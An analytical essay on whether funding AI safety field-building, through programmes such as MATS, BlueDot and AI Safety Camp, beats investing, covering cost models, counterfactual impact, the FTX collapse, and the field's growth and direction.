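In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published cost models that measure very different programmes in one unit, the quality-adjusted research year. One unit is a year of full-time work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop deliberately misleading inputs from fooling an AI system. The more relevant the work, the more units it counts for.

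For each participant, the model calculates:

research years = type of researcher × ability × sum over 60 years of (time spent on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

It does this once with the programme and once without. The benefit is the difference multiplied by the number of participants, and the cost-effectiveness is that benefit divided by the cost in millions of dollars.

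The Center's simplest example is an imaginary $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years. Without the programme, their research would have no relevance to safety. Each participant therefore adds 0.02 × 58, or 1.16, expected research years. The programme as a whole adds 11.6, or 58 research years per $1 million.

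The table shows how estimates for three real student programmes, in research years per $1 million, change as the model replaces these simple assumptions. The Atlas Fellowship was a ten-day programme for high school students.

| After allowing for | Atlas Fellowship | University student group | Undergraduate research stipends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 15 | 520 | 560 |
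| Chance of a research career | 39 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Ability and relevance | 340 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, and time | 4.7 | 140 | 340 |

The second row covers the chance of getting into a top PhD programme and then a good research post, with posts weighted so that a professor counts as ten scientists and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of a scientist. In the third row, ability makes little difference because the Center rated most students close to the average, but relevance makes a large difference because some participants move to subjects that the Center rated many times more useful than adversarial robustness.

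The totals in the last row are smaller by a factor of 20 to 70, mainly because of the time discount. The Center valued research 20% less for each year of delay. At that rate, research done eight years from now, when a student entering the third year of college might finish a PhD, is worth about a sixth as much as research done today. The Center reasoned that new research subfields often grow exponentially, so people who arrive early have more influence and do more work that nobody else would have done. Others think the most useful safety research needs more advanced AI systems to study, in which case later work could be worth more.

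This discount rate settles the choice between spending and investing before the model accounts for field-building. Money invested in shares at 5% could fund 1.63 times as much research after ten years, if research costs stay the same. But research done that late is worth only 11% as much in the model as research done now, so a donor who waits gets about 17% of the value. The models can therefore be used to compare field-building with direct work, but not with investing, because the discount rate already determines the result.

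For direct work, the Center used two hypothetical grants as baselines. One would pay a scientist for a year and the other a PhD student for five years. Both recipients would work on trojans, hidden behaviours planted in an AI system.

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
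| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize competition for professionals | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at a major conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Baseline: PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Baseline: scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

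All three professional programmes beat both baselines, mostly because they cost so little per person. The social event cost about $15 a head. The Center assumed that it shifted each guest's later research very slightly towards safety, which adds up across hundreds of established researchers. One reader calculated from the code that each guest was supposed to produce about half an extra research year, and found this surprising for a party. If the event didn't actually shift guests' research, it had no benefit. A donor also couldn't spend $1 million this way, and the Center expected socials to scale much worse than workshops or prizes.

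Other readers asked how paying one scientist for one year could produce 84 research years. The model's developers explained that they had rated trojans research as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness and had assumed a scientist ten times as able as the average. Multiplying these factors gives 100 research years, which the discounts reduce to 84. One reader then checked the published code, found every ability setting equal to one, and asked where the factor of ten for ability came from. Another asked how the Center had arrived at its ability figures for students.

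The ranking depends heavily on the tenfold assumption. Under it, the stipends are the only student programme that beats the baseline. If the scientist has average ability, the baseline drops to 17 per $1 million, and the student group and the summer course beat it too. Assuming a brilliant scientist for the baseline grant but average students for the programmes is odd, although it might be right for a funder who can spot brilliant scientists in advance.

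The Center called its inputs first guesses and said that results could differ by a factor of a thousand between two reasonable views about relevance. The ranking of the student programmes was more stable because their estimates share many assumptions. The models are therefore more useful for choosing between student programmes than for deciding how much to spend on students.

### Who would have joined anyway

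The estimated return on BlueDot Impact's AI safety courses depends heavily on the counterfactual share. In 2022 it offered 342 people places on its alignment course, at about £440 each. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 18 of them were working on AI safety when they were accepted, and that 123 were doing so more or less full time by early 2024, a gain of 105.

Of those 105, 85 had already said on their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot believes the course helped the 85 enter the field sooner and is the reason the other 20 are in it.

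The whole course cost about £150,000, or £1,200 for each graduate now in the field, £1,400 for each of the 105, and £7,500 for each of the 20. The last figure is about six times the first only because fewer people are counted as recruits.

Even the figure of 20 is uncertain. BlueDot Impact credits the course with all of them in its conclusion, but with only "most" of them earlier. Interest in AI rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so some people with no plans in January 2022 might have changed their minds anyway. But some of the 85 might have given up without the course.

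Bringing people into the field sooner also has some value. If the course brought the 85 in six months sooner on average, it gained about 42 years of work. If the 20 stay for ten years each, they add 200 years, which is most of the benefit. If transformative AI arrives after only two years, they add 40, and acceleration is worth about as much as recruitment.

An outside evaluation of AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams, made a similar correction. The camp's organizers paid the consultancy Arb Research $10,000 for it, and Arb's directors were alumni of the camp. The evaluators, Holton and Yagudin, looked up 101 past participants and found 21 who had first published on AI after the camp. Excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields left eight who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. Holton and Yagudin estimated that 5–10% of participants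 changed direction this way, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

They also asked who pays the new researcher afterwards. Supporting one through a typical nonprofit grant cost about $80,000 a year, several times the cost of recruiting them. If a company or a government pays, the original donor gets the later research free. If the donor pays, the donor gains only to the extent that the recruit's work is better than the next project the money would have funded.

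A discussion under the evaluation shows how sensitive these estimates are to their assumptions. One rough conversion into the Center for AI Safety's units gave the camp 333 research years per $1 million, assuming that each recruit would contribute ten discounted years. A reader pointed out that at a 20% discount rate, even an endless career is worth only five discounted years. Correcting this and counting only half the recruits as scientists reduced the figure to about 75. Allowing three years for a recruit to get started would halve that.

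### Graduates and rejected applicants

MATS had trained 446 fellows by the time it published *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. Its latest alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. In every cohort MATS could analyse, at least 83% of respondents reported working at an AI safety organization, and in most cohorts over 90% did. That is higher than the 80% MATS gives for its alumni as a whole, probably because successful alumni are more likely to answer. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact. In describing how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV and 24 professional connections.

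A programme that strengthens a graduate's CV doesn't always add to the field. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), the evaluation specialist Thomas-Walters explained that a graduate's new job is a gain to the field only if the graduate would not have reached it without the programme and the employer would not have found somebody equally good. Otherwise the programme has only changed who does the work. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that research fellowships could produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 alone, which may make the second condition harder to meet.

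If employers could have filled half of the 20 BlueDot recruits' jobs equally well with other people, the course added only ten people's work, at £15,000 each. (This assumes the people who missed out on the jobs did nothing else for the field.) No programme has published data on this.

Thomas-Walters checked 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group; the programmes relied on asking participants. In one MATS survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but that figure combines two quite different answers. In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have entered the field another way.

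Comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed would give much better evidence. Programmes already score their applicants, and anyone can look up where most of them work now. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort. About 600 reached the last stage and 120 received offers, which leaves hundreds of strong applicants without offers to follow. Thomas-Walters suggests checking who works full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and combining data from several programmes because most are too small on their own.

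Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to speed up the careers of very strong people, so it doesn't expect all of them to depend on the programme. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. Kidd also opposed one reader's proposal to choose fellows by lottery, because mentors are volunteers who want the best candidates and there may be only a few years left before AGI. But the comparison Thomas-Walters proposed doesn't require a lottery, since it uses decisions that MATS has already made.

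Somebody who had worked with ML4Good, another training programme, raised a better objection. The three best participants in a group of 15 may achieve more than the other 12 together, and a comparison around the cut-off would not measure the programme's effect on them. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right. But for a donor deciding whether to pay for ten more places, the people near the cut-off are the ones who matter, because they would get the places.

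### One multiplier turned into an annual rate

Giving What We Can has much better data than the AI safety programmes, because its results are in dollars and it publishes nearly all of its inputs. Its *2025 Impact evaluation* reports that it spent $2.3 million in 2025 and caused an estimated $16 million in donations to highly effective charities. That is a multiplier of 7, up from 6 for 2023 and 2024. New pledges grew by 24% in 2025, but pledgers dropped out faster than the group had expected, while those who stayed gave more over time.

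A multiplier of 7 isn't an annual rate, because the donations arrive over several decades. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, gives enough detail to work one out for a new pledge. The calculation needs these assumptions:

- The group spent $3.93 million over the two years. Whitfield also subtracts $3.93 million for what its staff could have given if they had taken better-paid jobs. Dividing the total of $7.85 million by the net gain of 1,347 pledges gives a cost of $5,829 per pledge. This charges everything to new pledges, even though some of the spending brought in other donations.
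- A pledger who records donations gives $8,491 a year. In the first year 59% of pledgers record any, and the share falls towards a floor of 28%, with the gap to the floor shrinking by 48% a year.
- Recorded gifts need to go up by 14% to allow for unrecorded ones. Of the total, 77% goes to highly effective charities, and 33% of that would not have happened without the group.
- The whole cost comes at the start, gifts arrive at the end of each year for 35 years, and keeping in touch with pledgers costs nothing more.

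On these assumptions, an average pledge brings in about $1,450 in the first year and $1,090 in the second, then settles at about $690 a year. A bank account that started with $5,829 and paid out the same amounts would need to earn 14.8% a year to last 35 years. That is the annual rate of return, almost three times the 5% benchmark.

The return depends heavily on the counterfactual share here too. It would be 57% a year if the group were responsible for everything its pledgers gave, but only 1.8%, well below the market, if it were responsible for 10%. The 33% comes from surveys that ask pledgers what they would have done otherwise, the same kind of evidence the AI safety programmes rely on. With all of Whitfield's conservative inputs together, the return is 1.7%, though Whitfield considers that combination very unlikely.

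The 14.8% doesn't compound, either, because the charities spend the money. If somebody instead put every gift into shares returning 5% a year as it arrived, they would have about $70,000 after 35 years. Putting the original $5,829 into the same shares would have produced $32,000. The $70,000 is equivalent to a return of only 7.4% a year on the $5,829.

### Recruits who recruit

None of these estimates tracks the people whom the first recruits bring in, on whom any compounding depends. Whitfield counts donations but not any wider effect on the growth of effective giving. The Center for AI Safety's models count participants' own research, and the figures from BlueDot and AI Safety Camp cover only people who took part.

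The calculation counts a recruit who persuades three colleagues the same as one who persuades nobody, which could make the returns look too low. It could also make them look too high. If a member who pledged in 2015 persuaded a friend to pledge in 2024, the friend is counted among the 1,347 new pledges and attributed to the group's spending in 2023 and 2024. An evaluator who doesn't track who recruited whom will attribute growth that earlier budgets paid for to current spending.

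Some recruits go on to recruit others. Kidd helped run an effective altruism group at the University of Queensland, took part in the MATS pilot and went to a 2022 workshop on AI risk in Berkeley. Kidd sent the MATS organizers a document on how to improve the programme, was invited to join them, and has co-led it since late 2022. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, told Bergal that students in Harvard's AI safety group had pushed him to apply for things. He later became the group's director.

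Bergal picked these accounts as good examples, so they don't show how common such people are. They also raise the counterfactual problem on a larger scale. The workshop and the Queensland group might each claim some credit for the hundreds of fellows MATS has trained under Kidd. But Stanford students had started MATS before Kidd joined, and somebody else might have run it nearly as well. If every programme in Kidd's past counted all those fellows, the combined total would be several times the actual number of fellows.

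To estimate how many extra people an average recruit brings in each year, a programme could ask new entrants who persuaded or trained them, then check how those people entered the field. Tracking rejected applicants would also help, because they may recruit people too.

An average could still mislead, because some recruits make it possible for many others to join. Commenting on the evaluation of AI Safety Camp, Kidd argued that the main limit on the field's size is the number of people who can lead research projects, since plenty of capable engineers already want to join. Nanda and several other mentors say that MATS helped them become research leads. A programme that turns one experienced researcher into a good mentor may therefore do more for the field's growth than one that places ten graduates in junior jobs, even though a count of placements would rank it much lower.

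## The boom and collapse of 2021 to 2023, and the objections about quality and direction

Effective altruists had what looked like overwhelming evidence that recruiting beats investing until the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, wiping out the fortune of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Early that year he had an estimated $24 billion and planned to give nearly all of it away. He often told journalists he had gone into finance only because effective altruists encouraged people to earn a lot and donate it.

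### The FTX money

In May 2022, MacAskill argued in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* that community-building was an investment with very high returns. He estimated that it had brought in more than $30 billion for about $200 million, a ratio of 150 to 1. If each dollar took ten years to produce its return, that is 65% a year. Bankman-Fried and a colleague at FTX, Gary Wang, were together worth $29.9 billion on paper, so their fortunes could account for nearly all of the money raised. MacAskill thought the ratio would be much higher than 10 to 1 even without another success like FTX. Even 10 to 1 over ten years would be 26% a year.

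MacAskill applied the same reasoning to future spending. A retreat that costs $200 per person pays for itself if each guest has more than a one in 500,000 chance of later donating $100 million because of it. He thought the real chance was far higher. By this standard, almost any spending on recruitment looks worthwhile, and the quality of the typical recruit hardly matters.

The FTX Future Fund, which MacAskill advised, opened in February 2022 and aimed to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By September it had awarded $160 million, including $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism (Kahn 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*). Some of this money probably brought people into the field. Seven of the 329 people in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey named the fund among the four main influences on their careers.

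The Future Fund's leaders resigned in November and said that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. People had expected it to supply as much as 40% of the year's longtermist grants from effective altruists, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022). When a funder of that size disappears, the others have to give two-thirds more to keep the total the same. Open Philanthropy did not try to fill the gap. It still expected to spend billions over the coming decades, but announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it would raise its bar for grants. Anyone who had hired staff because the Future Fund had promised them money faced the same kind of sudden stop as young scientists after the NIH doubling.

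### What the collapse says about waiting

Capital held for later can disappear, and FTX is the most dramatic example. But Bankman-Fried's fortune depended on one company in one volatile industry, and a donor with a broad portfolio did not face a comparable risk. A fortune with a 10% chance each year of vanishing completely has to grow 16.7% in every year it survives to match a safe 5% return on average. A donor with such a fortune should either diversify or give the money away sooner.

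The movement's other large fortune was concentrated too. In 2020, MacAskill put the potential assets of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Open Philanthropy, at $14 billion, and noted that they could shrink if, for example, Facebook's share price fell. In the week FTX failed, Kahn estimated Moskovitz's fortune at $6.8 billion. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but a drop of that size would have cancelled many years of ordinary returns.

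Money already spent was safer, but recipients could still end up having to repay it. People the fund had helped train by the autumn kept their training. But Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, later paid the FTX bankruptcy estate $26.8 million. That was everything its British and American arms had received from FTX in 2022, according to *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*.

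The 150-to-1 calculation also left out harm. MacAskill had pointed out in the same essay that a failed company can at worst go bankrupt, whereas a project meant to do good can do almost unlimited damage. If rare recruits with enormous effects account for most of the benefits of recruiting, they may also account for most of the harm. Any estimate of what the movement gained from recruiting Bankman-Fried has to subtract the savings his customers lost and the damage to everyone associated with him.

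The Centre for Effective Altruism had listed the loss of major donors and a major loss of reputation as separate risks in its filings with the British charity regulator, and both happened in the same week. The scandal is an obvious possible cause of Giving What We Can's slower pledge growth in 2023 and 2024, but not the only one.

### More people, lower average

MacAskill had worried about the movement's standards before the collapse. In 2013 the Centre for Effective Altruism rented its first office, an estate agent's basement where about a dozen people worked. It had initially offered salaries of £15,000. Few people would take such a job without believing in the cause, so an employer could infer something about applicants' motives from their willingness to accept low pay. With higher pay, employers lose that evidence. Higher pay also attracts capable people who won't live so frugally, which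 MacAskill thought was a great gain. Abundant funding can keep mediocre projects alive too, because a charity with a generous donor doesn't go bankrupt when its work is poor.

These worries lead to the main objection to judging a field by its size. A field's output is:

output = number of people × average contribution

If the number of people doubles and the average contribution falls by 40%, output rises by only 20%, since 2 × 0.6 is 1.2. Existing members must also spend time training the newcomers. The table starts with 100 people who produce 100 units of work a year and assumes the doubling takes three years.

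| | Output after doubling | Growth in output a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution unchanged | 200 | 26% |
| Average falls 40% | 120 | 6.3% |
| Same, and the first 100 people lose a tenth of their time to mentoring | 110 | 3.2% |
| Same, and they lose a fifth of their time | 100 | 0% |

Headcount grows by 26% a year in every row, but output clearly grows faster than shares only in the first. In the second, 100 newcomers add 20 units of work in total, so a funder who pays them ordinary salaries pays five times as much per unit as before. These figures exclude the coordination costs that Cotton-Barratt later thought he had neglected.

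The objection is weaker if newcomers improve. Suppose that after another three years each of them does 60% as much as an original member and no longer needs a mentor. Output is then 160, and growth over the six years averages 8.1% a year. A field that doubles again before its first recruits mature never gets this benefit, because it always has more beginners to train.

An average can also hide the differences between researchers that matter most. The 20 extra units might come mostly from two excellent researchers who produce eight units each, while the other 98 produce almost nothing. A funder who could have identified those two in advance would have saved a great deal of money and mentoring. If nobody could have, supporting the other 98 was part of finding them.

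### The Lightcone offices

The best-known criticism from inside the field came from people whose job was to help it grow. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, opened offices in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on AI risk and related problems. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month. More than 100 people had more or less permanent access, and 500 to 600 used the offices at some point. In early 2023 Lightcone decided to close them, and Oliver Habryka, who led it, and his colleague Ben Pace explained why in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023).

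Habryka's broader objection was that the offices were valuable only if the community around them was roughly on track, which Habryka had come to doubt. The FTX collapse strengthened that doubt, but Habryka had already written a long list of reasons in October 2022 to think that field-building might be doing harm. People worried about AI had played a large part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and talking about the danger seemed to have made more people want to build the technology. Habryka thought many self-described alignment researchers were mainly trying to make the field look respectable. Several promising researchers had said they thought more clearly after leaving Berkeley.

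In the formula, this means some contributions are negative. Take the field of 200 people with an output of 120, and suppose ten of the newcomers, who had been contributing a fifth of a unit each, move to jobs where each does enough harm to cancel the work of three original members. Output falls by 32 units to 88. That is less than the field produced before it doubled, so this kind of growth would be worse than leaving the money in the bank.

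Pace thought many newcomers had come for an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant people, or because they had noticed how freely funders were handing out money. One person who used the offices often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was curious about a piece of research or trying to work out what the community rewarded. Another newcomer claimed to be looking for the next Eliezer Yudkowsky but turned out to know little about Yudkowsky. Pace also saw little innovation in alignment research. Pace thought fewer than a dozen people had produced really great work, yet anyone who showed some intelligence quickly gained a reputation as a great researcher whom beginners should learn from.

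These are the impressions of two well-placed people, not measurements of anyone's work. Habryka admitted that some of the unease might be nostalgia from someone whose social circle was becoming more professional. Pace interviewed 16 people who used the offices, learned of benefits that hadn't been visible before, and became more hopeful about building such places.

Lightcone went on building. Its later venue, Lighthaven, mostly hosts events and charges for them, and gives long-term space to only 10 or 20 people, including Lightcone's own staff. In a comment on the original post, Lightcone said that charging had made relationships with users less sycophantic, and that it now felt good about the people it supported. So it learned to choose more carefully whom to help.

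There is little evidence about more recent entrants beyond selection figures and opinions. MATS turns away the great majority of its applicants, so it is hardly short of candidates, but that doesn't show whether the people it accepts are better or worse than those it accepted in 2022. Bergal wrote in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that many recent marginal hires at the larger safety organizations could found or help start a field-building group. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told Bergal that he didn't know how many of them could.

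One commenter on Bergal's post was much more pessimistic, and guessed that perhaps half of the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems' research ability. Another replied that the work attracts the smartest people, who will use those systems to improve themselves. If the first commenter is right, new researchers will contribute less on average than their predecessors, even if they are equally talented.

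### When newcomers follow the crowd

A field could keep its standards high and still grow in the wrong direction. The simplest model of how this happens is a Pólya urn. An urn holds balls of two colours. Someone draws one at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The colours represent research approaches, and each added ball represents a newcomer, who picks an approach with a probability equal to its current share of researchers.

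If six of the first ten researchers follow approach A, the next newcomer joins it with a probability of 60%. The expected number on A is then 6.6 out of 11, which is still 60%. Early shares therefore tend to persist whether or not the leading approach is good, even though they arise almost by accident. If the field starts with one researcher on each approach, A's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so there is a 20% chance that one approach ends up with more than 90% of the field.

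Late arrivals can do little about this. Suppose a field has 20 people, 18 on approach A and two on B. A funder who adds five people to B raises B's share from 10% to 28%, and B is likely to keep that share as the field grows. If the funder waits until the field has 1,000 people, with 100 on B, reaching 28% takes 250 more people and costs 50 times as much, because the field is 50 times as large.

This gives early money a separate return, because invested capital has to grow as fast as the field does to buy the same influence over its direction later. If the field grows tenfold in ten years, the capital has to grow 26% a year. The return doesn't depend on who caused the growth. A donor who pays for recruitment can't claim credit for people who joined because AI was in the news, but a donor who changes the field's direction also changes what those people work on.

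But the funder has to know which direction is good. The effects of early spending on a poor approach last just as long, and if B is equally likely to be better or worse than A by the same amount, the expected gain is zero. Ord's warning about nearsightedness applies here because a field is cheapest to steer early, when people know least about where it should go.

People also follow each other less closely than the urn model assumes. In the same example, suppose B is clearly the better approach and one newcomer in five recognizes this and joins it, while the other four follow the crowd. Without a funder's help, B's expected share then rises from 10% to about 59% by the time the field has 1,000 people. A fairly small number of independent thinkers can undo most of the lock-in, so it matters a lot whether a field attracts them. Habryka regretted giving in to strong social pressure to keep interesting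 but slightly awkward people out of the offices.

### Evidence from other sciences

Scientific citations behave somewhat like the urn. *The Matthew effect in empirical data*, a review of research on how success breeds success, describes the pattern in citations and in networks of collaborators. It also notes that papers with unusual combinations of ideas are more likely to have a large impact.

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) tested whether this gets worse as fields grow, using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They compared each year's 50 most-cited papers in a subject with the next year's. In a subject that publishes 1,000 papers a year, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.25, so the order changes a lot. At 100,000 papers a year, it is 0.74. They also measured the share of new papers that were disruptive,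 meaning roughly that later researchers cited the new paper instead of the work it built on. That share falls from 49% at 1,000 papers a year to 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000.

They suggest two reasons. Overloaded readers judge a new paper by its relation to famous ones, which pushes researchers to present their work as an extension of what everyone already knows. And when many new ideas arrive at once, they compete for attention and none has time to spread. Papers that join the most-cited 0.1% typically take nine years to get there in small fields and less than one year in the largest, so a good idea in a large field that doesn't catch on immediately probably never will.

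Electrical engineering shows the change within a single subject. When the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations and the bottom half received 43.7%. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7% and the bottom half only a little over 20%. In the simple urn model, a leader's expected share stays the same as the total grows, so newcomers fared worse in electrical engineering than they would in the model.

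Cause and effect are harder to establish, because a young field may try many ideas, settle on a fruitful one and then grow because of it. In that case, concentration is a sign of progress. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, accept that they can't rule this out, although they find that a field's size matters even after allowing for time. AI safety also surely produces far fewer than 100,000 papers a year. For a donor, the study is mainly a warning about what continued growth could do.

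Scientists' deaths provide better evidence on cause, because a death changes who leads a subject but little else about it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. They compared these scientists' small subfields with similar ones whose stars had lived. After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. After five years, the outsiders' extra papers had fully offset the decline.

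The outsiders' work was unusually good, at least by citations. They published about 38% more papers that ended up in the top 1%, but no more in the bottom quarter. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on different earlier research. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their power over money or journals to keep others out. The prospect of challenging a famous figure seems to have been enough to deter them. Fewer outsiders came in after a star's death where the star's collaborators formed a close group or controlled funding and publication.

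The life sciences consist of many small, semi-independent subfields, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. But if something similar happens in AI safety, an early leader who attracts a hundred followers may also deter outsiders who will never appear in a survey. Molecular nanotechnology's early promoters had a similar problem with chemists. More encouragingly, a subfield's direction could change within a few years once outsiders felt free to enter.

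### Which approaches are crowded

People in AI safety disagree about which approaches have too many followers. In 2022 Habryka worried about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Habryka thought it made unsafe systems look safe and turned them into better products, which drew more money into AI. The ideas Habryka considered most promising, such as slowing down AI development or enhancing human intelligence, were hard to discuss in the community. Pace complained that people kept framing debates as a choice between Yudkowsky and another early researcher, Paul Christiano. Meanwhile Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had far more money and staff than either and had barely explained his views on alignment.

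The argument continued in 2026 in the comments on Bergal's post. One commenter called most current alignment work useless, but added that this is true of most work in any field. They thought one more technical researcher was unlikely to make a big difference, and that helping people understand the situation or building tools for coordination would do more. They also thought a few technical approaches deserved much more investment, but that naming them was risky because people are good at redefining a promising label to cover what they already do. If so, counting researchers by the name of their approach would be a poor way to find out which approaches are neglected.

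Others thought the shortage was in different jobs. One reply listed policy researchers, managers, recruiters and operations staff among the people the field needs. The commenter who had worried about newcomers falling behind answered that people who can't contribute to research have trouble getting started, because potential mentors gain nothing from working with them.

Whether the next person should join a popular approach depends on how promising it is as well as how many people already work on it. Suppose progress on an approach grows with the square root of the number of people working on it. One more person then adds four times as much to an approach with 25 people as to an equally promising one with 400. But if the popular approach is more than four times as promising, the next person should join it. People in these disputes mostly disagree about how promising the approaches are, and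 counting researchers can't resolve that.

### Paying for variety, and the case of MATS

One reply to the objection about direction is that funders can deliberately support a variety of approaches while a field is small. In the urn model, starting with ten people on each of two approaches instead of one makes the result depend much less on chance. Each approach then has a 93% chance of ending up with between 30% and 70% of the field. A funder can do this without knowing which approach is better, as long as it supports both until there is evidence.

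MacAskill gave an example of how such spending could pay for itself. A funder makes 100 grants of $100,000, and 99 of them achieve nothing. The other reveals a project that can absorb $100 million and do 20% more good with it than the funder's next best option would. The $10 million of grants therefore produces a gain worth $20 million, and the funder would break even if only one grant in 200 succeeded. But this works only if the funder can recognize the success and is willing to stop funding the failures, which MacAskill feared easy money would discourage.

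The Future Fund had let many people outside its staff recommend grants, so that someone with an unorthodox idea had more than one place to go. This was a sensible way to avoid relying on a single funder's taste. But all of these people were giving away the same fortune and had to stop when it disappeared, which is why a field needs separate sources of money as well as separate judges.

Bergal accepts that field-building can do harm by misrepresenting important ideas to a wide audience, putting off people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, or giving power to people who make the field worse. Bergal's best guess is that the benefits have still been much larger, even counting Bankman-Fried. Bergal, a funder, says this is an overall impression and not a calculation. The more useful advice is to judge each kind of programme separately, since someone can be sceptical of mass publicity and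 still want to fund a research fellowship.

MATS is the strongest example on the side of growth. Shlegeris told Bergal that MATS and Redwood had followed different philosophies for getting more technical safety research done, and that it was very unclear which had worked better. He was glad of the huge amount of research MATS had helped produce. He said that a rule of thumb against working on MATS in its early days "seems to have gotten wrecked by posterity."

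Shlegeris's praise counts for more than most because he runs the organization that took the other path. But it concerns only one programme, which people remember because it succeeded, and the rule might have been good advice about a dozen others that nobody discusses. Bergal also collected his opinion for a post in favour of this kind of work.

Pace had seen MATS fellows up close, since some of them used the Lightcone offices, and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Many came for two and a half months, which Pace thought was far too much investment in people nobody yet knew well. Pace would rather have met them at a four-day workshop and then backed a few of the best. Pace's complaint was about the typical fellow, while Shlegeris was judging everything the programme had produced, so both could be right. A four-day workshop would have cost much less, but it might have missed people who needed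 the longer stay to show what they could do.

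## AI safety's growth to 2025 set against market returns

AI safety has grown quickly, however much MATS and similar programmes contributed. McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) that technical research had about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one) in September 2025, and that policy, governance and advocacy had another 500. McAleese's 2022 estimates for the two groups were 300 and 100.

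A rise from 400 to 1,100 in three years is growth of 40% a year, eight times the 5% benchmark for shares. But McAleese also fitted curves to the growth since 2010, which give 21% a year for technical FTEs, 24% for technical organizations and about 30% for non-technical work. Much of the gap comes from how McAleese counted.

### How McAleese counted

McAleese listed 70 technical organizations and nearly 50 others, with each one's founding year and current number of FTEs. The FTE figures are guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. For the large AI companies, McAleese counted only teams that work full time on safety, with 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

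One posted version lists 620 active technical FTEs and another lists 604, partly because the first included Apart Research twice. The non-technical organizations add up to 489 FTEs, which the summary gives as 500. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty about who belongs in the count.

McAleese's count mostly omits people who study AI safety in university departments without using that label, and it also leaves out several Chinese institutes. Readers said some of the guesses were too low and others too high. One said the Center for Human-Compatible AI had about 18 technical FTEs, not 10. Another said perhaps a quarter of the work at a Cambridge centre, listed with 25 FTEs, was relevant. A third noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had all gone up since the 2022 version, and suggested the latest count might be too low by 50% to 100%.

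Evidence from 2026 also points to an undercount. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot's courses now work full-time in AI safety. That would be almost everybody in a field of 1,100 FTEs, which is hard to believe unless BlueDot uses a much looser definition. In March, Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on AI's safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Olson meant this as an alarmingly small number, but a large airliner carries about 300 people, more than the 110 McAleese lists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together.

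### Why the growth rates disagree

McAleese's curves make growth look slower than it was because they assume that each organization has had its present size since the year it began. They therefore show Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010, when the company was new. A reader who knew the field in 2015 guessed that there were at most 30 researchers then, and McAleese agreed that the curve's figure of about 50 was too high.

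The 2022 count, by contrast, was too low because it left out organizations that McAleese added later. Growth since 2022 therefore looks faster than it was. The last row of the table gives the total FTEs of the organizations in the 2025 lists that already existed in 2022.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field, published totals | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |
| Technical work, published totals | 300 | 600 | 26% |
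| Other work, published totals | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Whole field, 2025 lists with each organization at its present size throughout | 680 | 1,093 | 17% |

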